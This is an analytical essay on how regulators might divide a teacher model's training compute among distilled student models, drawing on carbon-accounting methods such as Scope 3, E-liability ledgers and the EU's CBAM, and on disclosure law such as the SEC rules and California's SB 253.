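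How much this matters depends on the purpose of the cap. If a treaty is meant to slow the growth of the largest training runs, physical compute is a reasonable measure, because a distilled student is rarely much better than its teacher. If it is meant to limit how many companies have dangerous models, a regulator would also need a list of the models and who holds them, because one model trained from scratch with 8.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP has the same physical total as the teacher and its five students together.

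## Methods for dividing a teacher's compute among its students

Weight gives a natural way to share out a steel mill's emissions among its customers, but a teacher's training has no such measure, so a regulator that wants to divide it has to pick a convention. The European Commission picked zero, because its guidelines leave out the training of distillation teachers, and Casper and colleagues picked the full amount. Several rules fall in between, and all of them fit one formula:

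Student's total = S + x × T

T is again the compute used to train the teacher (3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the example with five students), S is the compute used for one student's data and training (1.1 × 10²⁶), and x is the share of T that the rule assigns to the student. A rule is balanced if the shares it assigns to everyone who uses the teacher, including ordinary customers, add up to one.

### Four rules for one teacher

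In the table, n is the number of students, d is the number of tokens one student takes from the teacher, and D is the number the teacher produces over its lifetime. Each student takes 20 trillion tokens. If that is 1 per cent of the teacher's lifetime output, D is 2,000 trillion.

| Rule | Share x | Teacher's training charged to each student (FLOP) | Student's total (FLOP) | Charged to all five for the teacher's training (FLOP) |
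|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attribution | 1 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Equal split | 1/n | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Split by tokens | d/D | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1.13 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Generation only | 0 | 0 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 0 |

Under full attribution, a developer can calculate its student's total without knowing who else used the teacher, and the figure never changes. But the students' totals overlap, so adding them would count the teacher's compute more than once. The total also doesn't reflect how much a student learned. A student that took 8 billion tokens for fine-tuning would be assigned the same 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP as one that took 20 trillion for pre-training.

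An equal split removes the overlap, but each developer's total then depends on how many students others train from the same teacher. When a sixth student is added, each share falls from 6 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developers of the first five have to restate their figures. If nobody restates, the first student's share stays at T, the second's at T/2, the third's at T/3, and so on. After five students the shares add up to (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)T, or about 2.3 times the teacher's compute.

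Restating students' shares as new students are trained also creates a loophole. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and five students split a teacher's 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP equally. A student that used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of its own compute has a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is over the threshold. If the teacher's owner trains three more students, however small, that student's share of the teacher's compute falls to 3.75 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its total falls to 9.75 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is under the threshold.

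Splitting by tokens gives large users large shares, and adding tiny students barely changes the split. It also gives sensible results for hidden teachers. If the five students are the teacher's only users, each takes a fifth of its output and gets 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as under the equal split. If the only user is a single student, it gets all of the teacher's training compute. But if the teacher also serves millions of customers, its students get almost none of that compute, even if they learned just as much from the teacher. The 8 billion fine-tuning tokens, for example, would account for only 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

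Counting only the generation run requires the least information, since the developer has the logs or the invoice. The totals across models still add up as long as somebody else records the teacher's training. If the owner never releases the teacher and no rule requires the owner to report, the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train it are not counted in any model's total.

A regulator could also divide T in proportion to revenue, as carbon accountants sometimes do when one process yields several products. Suppose a developer buys its 20 trillion tokens for $80 million and the teacher earns $4 billion over its life. The student's share is 2 per cent, twice its share by tokens, because the teacher's other customers paid about half as much per token. A discount would lower the compute assigned to the student, and the rule cannot be applied to a teacher used only in-house, which earns no revenue. *Allocating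 Emissions Among Co-Products* (2016) examines cerium oxide from mines that also produce iron, and palm oil from mills that also produce palm meal. In both cases, the allocation rule had a large effect on emissions, the buyer's profit and social welfare.

### Forecasting how much a teacher will be used

The split by tokens has D in the denominator, and nobody knows D until the teacher's owner stops using it. Carbon accountants have the same difficulty when they spread the emissions from training a model over the requests it will answer, which they call amortisation. In July 2026 Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues, in *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, set out how this could work. All of them are on Amazon's staff. They start from a simple division:

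Training emissions per request = total training emissions / total lifetime requests

A model's lifetime and its traffic are both uncertain. Companies replace a model when a better one appears, which may happen after weeks or years. Among the models Bashir and colleagues list, Claude 2 lasted about 13 months and GPT-4 about 25. Traffic also changes suddenly. ChatGPT's rose by 55 per cent after OpenAI released GPT-4o, and a rise of that size over a model's whole life would cut the share of training assigned to each request by about a third.

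They recommend that the owner begin with a cautious estimate of the model's lifetime use, based on how long comparable models have lasted. The owner would revise the estimate every quarter or year and apply the new rate to later requests. When it retires the model, it would recalculate the rate from actual use, spread any emissions still unassigned over the requests the model served, and correct the figures it published earlier.

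Suppose the imaginary teacher's owner expects it to produce 100 trillion tokens a month for 20 months. The rate is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP divided by 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, or 1.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a student that uses 20 trillion tokens is assigned 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the owner retires the teacher after ten months, half the teacher's compute is still unassigned. The final rate doubles and the student's share rises to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the student's total rises by less than 3 per cent, because writing the data and training the student make up nearly all of that total.

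The forecast matters far more for a teacher with few users. If the owner forecasts the same 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens but the five students turn out to be the only customers, each student's correct share is 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the provisional one. A smaller student with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of its own compute, including the compute used to generate its 20 trillion tokens of data, would be counted at 5.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at first and 1.1 × 10²⁶ after the correction. It would cross a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP only because its share was revised, perhaps long after its release.

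A regulator could avoid this by dividing by the tokens the teacher has produced so far. After one month, the student's 20 trillion tokens out of 100 trillion give it a share of 20 per cent, or 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. After 20 months the share falls to 1 per cent. The early figures are too high, but that gives the owner a reason to report the teacher's use promptly. An owner that wanted to cheat by halving the 20 per cent share would have to generate another 100 trillion tokens, which takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, two thirds of the compute used to train the teacher.

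A student's share also depends on the unit used to measure the teacher's work. Bashir and colleagues point out that a one-word classification and a 4,000-token conversation both count as one request, though the resources they take can differ sixfold within a single model. They recommend tokens for language models and processor time for comparing different kinds of model. In distillation from probabilities, the teacher generates no tokens, so counting output tokens would give the student a share of zero. Counting operations avoids that problem. In the example, the teacher performs 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP over its working life and 4 × 10²⁵ for each student's dataset, so each student's share is again 1 per cent.

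A teacher's retirement is less definite than a chatbot's. The owner can withdraw the model from sale, close its account with a final reconciliation, and still generate training data from the weights for years. According to Bashir and colleagues, no standard specifies how to count updates. The owner may treat each update as a new model, so that the rate jumps, or add its compute to the original's and recalculate the rate.

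T also depends on which work the owner counts. The final training run produced 37 per cent of the whole project's emissions for the language model BLOOM, about half for OLMo and 4 per cent for the speech model Moshi. BLOOM's training emissions range from 24.7 to 123.8 tonnes depending on what is included. Bashir and colleagues estimate that such choices, combined with those about units and lifetimes, can make two defensible figures for the same model differ more than a hundredfold. If the imaginary teacher had BLOOM's ratio, and compute were proportional to emissions, counting the whole project would raise T from 3 × 10²⁶ to about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP before any of it was divided among students.

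Training emissions are hardest to divide for open models, because thousands of organisations run them on their own machines and nobody knows the total use. If every company that uses Llama 3 reports all of the model's training emissions, the same tonnes are counted thousands of times, and if none does, they are not counted at all. The international standard for life-cycle assessment, ISO 14044, offers three ways to handle a shared process, and Bashir and colleagues think none fits. Dividing by physical use requires data that nobody has, and dividing by revenue requires data that companies will not disclose. Widening the study to cover all the products does not help, because the products do different jobs. Bashir and colleagues list three candidate conventions: only the trainer reports the training, the trainer publishes an emissions figure per download or per call, or each user declares a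 fraction and explains it. None is yet a standard. A figure per download would suit teachers poorly, since one download can be used to train any number of students.

### Charging customers for a share of training

Customers of AI companies already have a working method for carrying part of a model's training emissions. Llopis-Garcia (2026), in *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, treats AI services as ordinary purchases in Scope 3. Llopis-Garcia works at SOMA AI, a Barcelona company. The customer takes the token count from its bill and multiplies it by an emission factor for the model and region. The factor has four parts, covering the electricity, the manufacture of the chips, the construction of the data centre, and the model's final training runs where the developer has disclosed them. For the training part, the method divides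 the run's emissions by the model's lifetime tokens:

N = (S_life / 12) × 365 × V

N is the number of tokens the model serves over its lifetime, S_life is its service life in months, and V is the number of tokens it serves each day. With a 20-month life, the imaginary teacher would reach 2,000 trillion tokens by serving about 3.3 trillion a day.

Llopis-Garcia's factor for a medium-sized model on an average grid is 0.039 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per million tokens, so a student developer that bought 20 trillion tokens would record 780 tonnes. Llopis-Garcia also cites an August 2026 proposal by Bistline and colleagues with a default of 0.1 kilograms per million tokens for training alone, or 2,000 tonnes for the same purchase. Different assumptions about the models may explain part of the gap, but it is large for two methods published within months of each other. Counting all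 model development instead of only the final runs multiplies Llopis-Garcia's factor by 1.5 to 2.9. Llopis-Garcia claims the factor is traceable but says nobody has tested it against metered energy.

A compute version could use the same bill. The owner of the imaginary teacher would state 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per million tokens for running the model and 1.5 × 10¹⁷ for the tokens' share of training, and a buyer of 20 trillion tokens would enter 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Buyers cannot get these numbers at present. According to Llopis-Garcia, no major provider publishes even its energy use per token, and the AI Act requires providers to give their energy documentation to the authorities on request but does not require them to give it to customers.

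### Passing compute along with the goods

Robert Kaplan of Harvard Business School and Karthik Ramanna of the University of Oxford want to replace estimates of this kind with bookkeeping. Kaplan and Ramanna (2021) compared Scope 3 reporting to a company adding the profits of all its suppliers and customers to its own income. Under their alternative, the E-liability method, a company records its direct emissions as a debt, adds the debts it took over with its purchases, divides the total among its products, and passes each product's share to its buyer. Each tonne is then in only one company's account at a time. In the steel example, the power plant passes 1,000 tonnes to the steelmaker, which passes 5,000 to the carmaker, which passes 5,300 to the buyers of its cars.

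In *E-ledgers Carbon Accounting*, Kaplan and Ramanna (2026) describe the method's entries in detail. The seller and the buyer record matching entries for each sale. A company that buys a machine records the machine's emissions in a separate column and moves them to its products in proportion to time or use, as it would depreciate the machine's price. An auditor checks the proportion. All emissions must end up in some product because, in Kaplan and Ramanna's words, "emissions cannot disappear or be destroyed". Similar units made in the same way must also carry the same emissions. This rules out splitting a teacher's compute equally among its students, because students that bought fewer tokens would be assigned more compute per token.

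If a regulator treats the teacher as a machine, the books for one dataset look like this:

| Event | Teacher's owner (FLOP) | Student's developer (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Owner trains the teacher | + 3 × 10²⁶ | |
| Owner generates the dataset | + 4 × 10²⁵ | |
| Owner sells the dataset | − 4.3 × 10²⁵ | + 4.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Developer trains the student | | + 7 × 10²⁵ |
| Balance | 2.97 × 10²⁶ | 1.13 × 10²⁶ |

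The balances add up to 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, exactly what the chips performed. If the owner sells the same dataset to nine more developers, the total no longer matches. To make it match, each of the ten buyers would have to count a tenth of the dataset's compute, and the first buyer's entry would depend on a forecast of how many others would follow.

Depreciation is also a problem because it can leave later students with no share of the teacher's compute. If a company writes off its teacher over 20 months, a student trained on it in the twenty-first month is assigned none of that compute, although the teacher works as well as it did on its first day. Depreciating by use delays this, but the same thing happens once the teacher has produced the number of tokens its owner forecast.

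Many carbon accountants reject the method even for ordinary goods. The World Resources Institute (WRI) lists many objections in *E-Ledgers vs. GHG Protocol Approaches to Emissions Reporting*. WRI helped to found the GHG Protocol and has a standard to defend, while Kaplan and Ramanna co-founded a non-profit to promote theirs. WRI calls double counting one of the Protocol's "greatest strengths" because it leads several companies to work on the same emissions. It warns that under the new method sellers could pass their emissions on to customers and lose interest in reducing them. An oil company's account would also omit emissions from burning its fuel, which typically make up about 90 per cent of its total under the present scopes. The journal article *A commentary on E-liability* (2024) similarly concludes that the new parts of the method cause a harmful loss of information.

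Others doubt that enough companies would take part. *E-liabilities* (Gillenwater, 2024) describes the idea as cost accounting mixed with "dreams of a universal carbon pricing mechanism". Trellis quotes Gillenwater, who advises the GHG Protocol, calling the system "brittle" because each company depends on every company upstream of it. WRI points to a trial at the Indonesian tyre maker GT Tire that covered only four of 200 raw materials.

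Kaplan and Ramanna reply that those four materials made up 86 per cent of the tyre's weight and that a second phase reached 95 per cent. They also argue that adoption can start with a few companies, which use industry averages where their suppliers have no figures and so give their own customers slightly better data than before. In a simulation they cite, this process reached auditable accuracy after as few as five rounds, assuming the number of participants grew geometrically. For suppliers that refuse to report, they suggest a default from the high end of the range for that product. A compute regulator could do the same when a teacher's owner does not disclose the teacher's training compute. If outside estimates run from 10²⁶ to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the regulator would use the upper figure until the owner supplied a better one.

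The argument has become political since several large emitters took up the idea. IPE reports that David Blood, who founded Generation Investment Management, and the economist Nicholas Stern were among eight signatories of a statement against a ledger-based plan from the International Chamber of Commerce and Carbon Measures. Carbon Measures' backers include ExxonMobil, BASF and Bayer. NewClimate Institute fears that companies could use such ledgers to shed responsibility for most of their emissions. Carbon Measures says it wants to complement the present system, but NewClimate Institute doubts this because ExxonMobil has publicly attacked the Protocol.

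The loss of downstream information matters less for compute, because the ledger has no downstream line. The transfer of responsibility is a bigger problem. As the teacher's owner sells tokens, the teacher's compute balance falls towards zero, even though the owner still holds the weights and can train new students or have the weights stolen. The student's developer would likewise pass its compute on to the student's users. A regulator would therefore have to apply any threshold to the compute a model carried before its owner passed any on.

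### Precursors at the EU border

The EU traces emissions through a supply chain for tax purposes. S&P Global reports that since 1 January 2026 the EU has charged a fee on imported steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity, so that importers face the same carbon price as European producers. The scheme is the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). For goods made from other goods on its list, which it calls precursors, the importer adds the precursors' emissions to those of the final step:

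E = A + sum of (Mᵢ × eᵢ)

E is the total for the imported goods, A the emissions from making them, Mᵢ the amount of each precursor used and eᵢ its emissions per tonne. Suppose a factory emits 0.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide making a tonne of screws from 1.1 tonnes of purchased steel, and making the steel emitted 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne. The total for the screws is 2.3 tonnes. Without the precursor rule it would be 0.1, and a foreign mill could avoid nearly all of the fee by turning its steel into screws before shipping it. A developer does something similar when it keeps the teacher hidden and sells only the student.

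In the compute version, A is the student's own 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, M is the 20 trillion tokens, and e is the compute per token. The result depends on what e includes. CBAM counts the fuel a mill burns to make steel but not the emissions from building the mill. If the teacher's training is like building a mill, e covers only the generation run and the student's total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the Commission's answer under the AI Act. Under Kaplan and Ramanna's ledger, e would also include a depreciated share of the teacher's training compute.

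Leaving out the emissions from building a steel mill makes little difference to the footprint of its steel, because the mill runs for decades. Leaving out a teacher's training compute also makes little difference if the teacher serves the public. The hypothetical teacher takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and spends 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP on its users over its life, so training is about 7 per cent of the total. If the five students were its only users, it would spend 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on their data, and training would be 60 per cent of the total. A regulator could leave out training for teachers on general sale and count it for teachers used only to make students.

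CBAM also limits the paperwork in ways a compute rule could copy. It traces only precursors on its own list, and a regulator could likewise trace only teachers above, say, 10²⁵ FLOP. Importers without data from the producer can use default values. The fee is also reduced by any carbon price paid in the country of origin. Under a compute cap, the equivalent would be a deduction for any allowance the teacher's owner had already used to train it. CBAM's main weakness is that it depends on data from foreign producers, who may have little reason to share it. A steelmaker whose customers sell to Europe has some reason to cooperate, but if a rival takes a teacher's outputs without permission, the teacher's developer might not know which student was trained on them.

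### Sharing between seller and buyer

Shared responsibility divides each emission between the seller and the buyer. ISA (2024), the Centre for Integrated Sustainability Analysis in Sydney, proposes that each company keep half of its own emissions and half of those passed on by its suppliers, and pass the other half to its customers in proportion to what they buy.

In the steel example, the power plant keeps 500 tonnes and passes on 500. The steelmaker then has 4,500, keeps 2,250 and passes on 2,250. The carmaker has 2,550, keeps 1,275 and passes 1,275 to the people who buy its cars. The amounts held by the three companies and the car buyers add up to 5,300 tonnes, so there is no double counting, and every company remains responsible for part of the emissions it helped to cause.

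The imaginary teacher's owner would keep 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of its training and pass on the same amount. If the five students are the only customers, each takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half of what it would take under an equal split. This meets WRI's complaint about sellers who hand over the whole burden, but the half is arbitrary, and companies can exploit it. If the owner sells through a data broker, the broker keeps half of what it receives, and each student's share drops to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A second broker would halve it again. Treating a corporate group as one developer would deal with subsidiaries, but not with independent brokers. A rule could require brokers to pass on everything they receive, because reselling data takes no training compute.

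### Charging more than the total

These methods for dividing emissions all aim for shares that add up to one. *Carbon-Optimal and Carbon-Neutral Supply Chains*, a 2011 working paper by Caro, Corbett and colleagues, called the focus on avoiding double counting "misguided" when the purpose is to set incentives. The published version, *Double counting in supply chain carbon footprinting*, calls for shares that add up to more than one. It builds on earlier work on joint production in teams and on warranties, which raise similar questions about shared effort.

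With balanced shares, the shortfall in effort grows with the number of firms. Suppose five firms can each remove r tonnes from a shared process at a cost of c × r² / 2, and each tonne does harm worth p. A firm that pays for a share x of the emissions removes tonnes until the next one would cost more than x × p, so r = x × p / c. The best result for society is r = p / c, which requires x = 1 for every firm. If p is $100 and c is $10, each firm should remove 10 tonnes. Under an equal split each removes 2, so together they remove 10 tonnes instead of 50. Charging every firm for all the emissions collects five times the harm in tax, but a government could return the excess as a fixed rebate that does not depend on any firm's effort.

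*Incentives and Emission Responsibility Allocation in Supply Chains* offers an alternative whose shares add up to the total. It divides emissions by the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that assigns each participant the average of what it adds, taken over every order in which the participants could have joined. If all five students need the teacher in full, they get equal shares. Suppose instead that a teacher trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would have been good enough for three of the students, while the other two needed the full 3 × 10²⁶. All five share the first 10²⁶, at 2 × 10²⁵ each. The two demanding students split the remaining 2 × 10²⁶, which brings their shares to 1.2 × 10²⁶ each. However, someone has to judge how strong a teacher each student needed, and every developer would claim to need a weak one.

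The case for charging everyone in full depends on their being able to reduce the shared quantity, so it fits compute badly. The teacher's 3 × 10²⁶ training operations are finished before a student's developer gets involved, so the developer cannot reduce them, and using the teacher again does not add to them. Suppose a government charged $10 million for every 10²⁵ FLOP. The charge for the teacher's training would be $300 million, and charging the owner and all five students in full would raise $1.8 billion. A developer that expected to gain $200 million from a student would drop the project rather than pay another $300 million, although the student would not have added to the teacher's training compute.

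Customers have some influence over a teacher's size before it is trained, because an owner that expects buyers to avoid tokens assigned a large share of the training compute may train a smaller model. Steel buyers influence mills in the same way, but a mill also burns less coal for each tonne it doesn't sell. A teacher's owner that loses one student out of five will probably train much the same model.

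The argument holds up better for safety duties, because the teacher's owner can remove instructions for making weapons from the data it sells, and the student's developer can test the student for anything that got through. Giving both of them full duties requires no tax and does not count the teacher's compute twice in anyone's total. It would matter only when different companies own the two models, because a developer that trains both already bears all the consequences of skimping on either job.

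## What companies leave out and how work moves across the boundary

Any method for dividing a teacher model's compute depends on someone reporting it first. The Corporate Standard makes Scope 3 reporting optional, so carbon accounting has a long record of what companies report when they have a choice.

### What technology companies left out

Klaaßen and Stoll (2021), in *Harmonizing corporate carbon footprints*, estimated how much 56 technology companies had omitted. They compared the companies' public reports with their answers to CDP, an organisation that collects environmental data from companies by questionnaire, and corrected three kinds of error:

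- Some companies gave the public a lower Scope 3 figure than they gave CDP.
- Some figures covered only part of a category, such as the direct suppliers but not the suppliers' suppliers. Klaaßen and Stoll replaced these with estimates based on the median for comparable companies with complete figures.
- Some companies left out a relevant category altogether.

The public reports omitted 391 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, 202 million upstream and 189 million downstream. Adding these emissions roughly doubled the companies' combined footprint, but it quadrupled the median company's footprint and raised one company's by a factor of 185. Companies with large reported footprints must therefore have left out proportionally less than the others.

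These figures are estimates. When the peer median replaces a company's own figure, it overstates the emissions of a company that is cleaner than its peers, and the method never lowers a figure that a company reported itself. Klaaßen and Stoll also assumed that Scope 1 and 2 figures were complete, because companies calculate them mainly from internal data.

Earlier research they cite found similar omissions. In 2013, large American companies reported on average less than a quarter of their upstream emissions. French companies published lower totals in their own reports than they gave CDP, mostly because they left out some or all of Scope 3, and since they had the larger figures, they evidently chose not to publish them.

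Other companies could not get the data. CDP gathers figures from more than 5,500 direct suppliers of 115 large companies, and only a third of those suppliers report any Scope 3 emissions of their own, so the data often stops one step up the supply chain. A student model's developer would have the same trouble if the teacher model had been distilled from an older model at a third company.

None of this shows that companies moved emissions to their suppliers to report less. Omission and outsourcing are separate problems, and companies also outsource to save money or to use a supplier's expertise. The comparison of Apple with Samsung shows how much outsourcing can change a company's Scope 1 and 2 figures, but not why companies outsource.

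### How lawmakers handled Scope 3

In 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, proposed climate disclosure rules that included Scope 3. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government, says in *SEC’s Recission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) that it asked the SEC to reconsider how broad the Scope 3 part was. The final rules of March 2024 covered only Scopes 1 and 2, according to a trade association's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026).

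The SEC may rescind its rules even though it dropped Scope 3 from them. Mondaq's *Rescinded, Required, Pending* (2026) reports that the rules went on hold in April 2024, while opponents challenged them in court, and that the SEC stopped defending them in March 2025. On 29 May 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind them entirely, calling them "a dramatic overreach" of its legal authority. It received more than 19,000 comments, most of them form letters, and told the court on 31 August that it was still reviewing them. The rescission still needs a final vote by the commissioners.

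California's SB 253 phases in Scope 3 reporting. The law applies to American companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. They had to report Scopes 1 and 2 from 2026, with Scope 3 to follow in 2027. In the first year, state officials let companies submit reports they had already written for another purpose, according to Holland & Knight's *Proceed With Caution* (2026). According to Mondaq, a company that in December 2024 had no emissions data and no plans to collect any could send an explanatory statement instead. The maximum penalty is $500,000 a year, less than 0.05 per cent of a covered company's revenue.

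On 9 November 2026, the day before the first reports were due, a divided panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled on a free-speech challenge from business groups. It let the Scope 1 and 2 reporting requirements stand but held that the Scope 3 requirement was probably unconstitutional. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the majority saw Scopes 1 and 2 as facts about a company's own operations that bear on investment. It applied a much stricter test to Scope 3 because Scope 3 concerns what other companies do.

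Poor data counted heavily against California. A company can ask its suppliers for figures or use industry averages. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court thought neither was accurate enough to justify a legal duty to report when California could encourage voluntary reports or make its own estimates. The majority also accepted studies finding that mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting reduced emissions by about 7 to 8 per cent, but California had submitted no comparable evidence for Scope 3.

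The ruling is preliminary. The trial court still has to decide whether SB 253 can remain in force without its Scope 3 requirements. If it cannot, the Scope 1 and 2 requirements could be struck down as well. The parties had until about 23 November to ask for a rehearing, and the case could also go to the Supreme Court. Before the ruling, state staff had suggested requiring only five of the fifteen Scope 3 categories.

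Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 253, called it absurd that a company could "contract out your carbon emissions to other entities and wash your hands of it", according to California Political Review's *California is at the center of the corporate emissions fight* (2026). His complaint applies to AI companies. Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) reports that SB 253 covers about 2,500 firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which had published a carbon report before. If the two companies count their rented chips in Scope 3, as cloud customers usually do, their Scope 1 and 2 reports will omit most of the emissions from training and running their models. Those emissions will appear in the cloud companies' totals, mixed with those of their other customers.

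### A floor on coverage

The GHG Protocol's March 2026 drafts would replace the present choice with a minimum. A company would have to report at least 95 per cent of the Scope 3 emissions within the required boundary of each category. It could leave out the rest, including items too small to be worth calculating, if it disclosed and justified the omissions. For Scopes 1 and 2, the tentative limit on omissions is 1 per cent.

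To show that it has left out no more than 5 per cent, a company would have to estimate 100 per cent every year, though it could use rough methods, such as a quick survey of where the largest emissions lie. Members of the working group asked whether a company that has already estimated an item might as well report it, which would make the exclusion pointless. They considered minimums from 80 to 100 per cent, and 87 per cent of them supported the 95 per cent rule. The reason for a fixed number was that companies had left out whole categories as insignificant or beyond their influence, even when those categories were part of their business.

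A second proposal would require companies to divide each Scope 3 figure by the type of data behind it. One of two options would show how much of the figure rested on specific data about the activity and its emissions, and how much came from multiplying money spent by an average emission factor. Companies that could not or would not do this could label their emissions "Unclassified". The GHG Protocol cautions that data type alone does not indicate quality, since a supplier's own figure can be wrong and an average can be close. The working group also considered numerical quality scores, but 80 per cent of its members supported the division by type.

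Such a division would show how little of the imaginary student's lineage total its developer can measure. If the developer bought the dataset from another company, its logs would cover the 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the student, or 17 per cent of the total. The seller could report the compute used to write the data, another 10 per cent. The figure for the remaining 73 per cent, used to train the teacher, might come from an outside estimate whose high end is nine times its low end.

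Another draft rule would stop companies from assigning themselves a share of a diversified supplier's total emissions. The equivalent practice in a compute ledger would be to divide all of Google's compute by its revenue and use that ratio to assign compute to a customer for a Google teacher model. The result would mostly reflect Google's search and advertising work.

### Moving compute off a developer's own lines

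Renting chips, buying data and hiring another firm are ordinary business decisions that each move compute out of a developer's direct line. Suppose the imaginary developer trains the teacher, writes the dataset and trains the student within one year. The table shows its account for that year if it does all the work itself and if it moves part of the work elsewhere. The upstream line includes the full compute of any teacher the developer uses but does not own.

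| What the developer does | Direct (10²⁵ FLOP) | Rented (10²⁵ FLOP) | Upstream (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on its own chips | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Rents chips to train the student | 34 | 7 | 0 |
| Buys the dataset from another company | 7 | 0 | 34 |
| Hires another company to pre-train the student | 35 | 0 | 6 |
| Buys the dataset, hires out pre-training and rents chips for post-training | 0 | 1 | 40 |

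Every row totals 41. In the last row, the developer has no direct compute, although its student model depends on the same operations.

Renting chips does not help a developer stay below the current thresholds, which count owned and rented chips together. It would help only under a rule based on who owns the hardware.

Buying the dataset has a larger effect, cutting the developer's direct and rented compute from 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 7 × 10²⁵. If a law limited each developer to 10²⁶ FLOP a year on owned and rented chips, the developer could comply by buying the dataset from a supplier. The supplier would then exceed the limit, unless it had trained the teacher before the law took effect or worked in a country without such a law. If the supplier is abroad and reports to nobody, a regulator would see the teacher's compute only in the buyer's upstream line.

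Full attribution shows more of a shift between companies than allocation by tokens does. If the developer divided the teacher's training by tokens, its upstream entry would be 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 3.4 × 10²⁶, and the rest would stay with the seller.

Splitting one training run between firms is harder to detect. Suppose four companies take turns training a model, each starting from the previous company's weights and using 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. All four stay below a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per developer, but the finished model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The last company would report the other 2.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP as upstream compute. A rule that counts the compute used to train inherited weights, as the European Commission's does, would also catch the model.

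When a developer hires a contractor, where the contractor's operations are counted depends on who directs the work. A contractor that follows the developer's instructions on the design, the data and the length of the run is much like a cloud company, so its operations belong in the developer's rented line. If the contractor designs the model itself and sells the weights, its operations belong upstream.

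Legal tests can also give companies a reason to split. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Foundational SB 253 And SB 261 Regulation* (2026) reports that California applies its $1 billion revenue test to each business entity separately. A group with two subsidiaries that each earn $900 million could fall outside the law, although a single company with the same total revenue would be covered. A compute rule that treated the whole corporate group as one developer would avoid this problem.

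These examples show what a developer could do. OpenAI and Anthropic already rented nearly all their chips when compute rules were new or not yet in force, so their reliance on cloud companies is poor evidence that they were trying to avoid the rules. Moving work between companies would not help anyone get around a worldwide cap that counted every operation at the chip.

### How small an item can be ignored

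A ledger also needs a rule for items too small to matter. *Measuring Training Compute*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, would accept approximations that together change a model's total by less than 5 per cent. Its examples are small steps in the model's calculations, such as adding constants called bias terms or normalising the values that pass between layers. The brief does not discuss teacher models or synthetic data. Its 5 per cent applies to simplified arithmetic, whereas the GHG Protocol's 5 per cent would let a company leave out whole activities.

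The Forum would also leave out some larger items. If several variants of one foundation model exceeded a threshold, the developer would have to report only the best one in a period of about six months. In the earlier example, the teacher's owner adapted the teacher into five products, using 10²⁵ FLOP for each. Reporting only one would leave out 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of adaptation, or 11 per cent of the compute behind the whole family.

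The effect of a percentage limit depends on how high it is and what it applies to. Under the Commission's count, the imaginary student has a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the developer could leave out 5 per cent of that total, the count could fall to 1.045 × 10²⁶, still above a threshold of 10²⁶. If it could leave out 20 per cent, the count could fall to 8.8 × 10²⁵, below the threshold.

A limit on each item would be even looser. The student's post-training is 9 per cent of its total. If the developer bought its data in two halves from different suppliers, each half would account for 18 per cent. A 20 per cent limit per item would then let the developer leave out all three items and report 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a little over half the true figure. The Forum and the GHG Protocol both avoid this by applying their limits to the total omitted.

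Whether work passes a percentage threshold also depends on the total it is measured against. Epoch AI estimates that data generation for phi-4 used compute equal to 25 per cent of pre-training, or 20 per cent of the two combined. Under a 20 per cent rule, whether this work counts would depend on which total the drafters meant, while a 5 per cent rule would count it either way.

A 5 per cent limit on omissions can make sense even when two standard methods of measuring the same quantities differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, because an omission always lowers the total, while measurement errors can go in either direction.

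A percentage limit is difficult to apply to upstream compute because the developer has to know the total. If it does not know how much compute went into a closed teacher model, it cannot show that it left out less than 5 per cent. A limit in tokens would be easier to check. For example, a developer could leave out any outside model that supplied fewer than a billion tokens, using the invoice to confirm the count.

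### Whether to require the upstream line

American business groups argue that tracing emissions through long supply chains is difficult and expensive, and exposes companies to accusations of greenwashing. The cost objection is weaker for compute because a carmaker buys from thousands of suppliers, while a student model usually has only a handful of teachers, all chosen by its developer, apart from any chatbot text in its web data.

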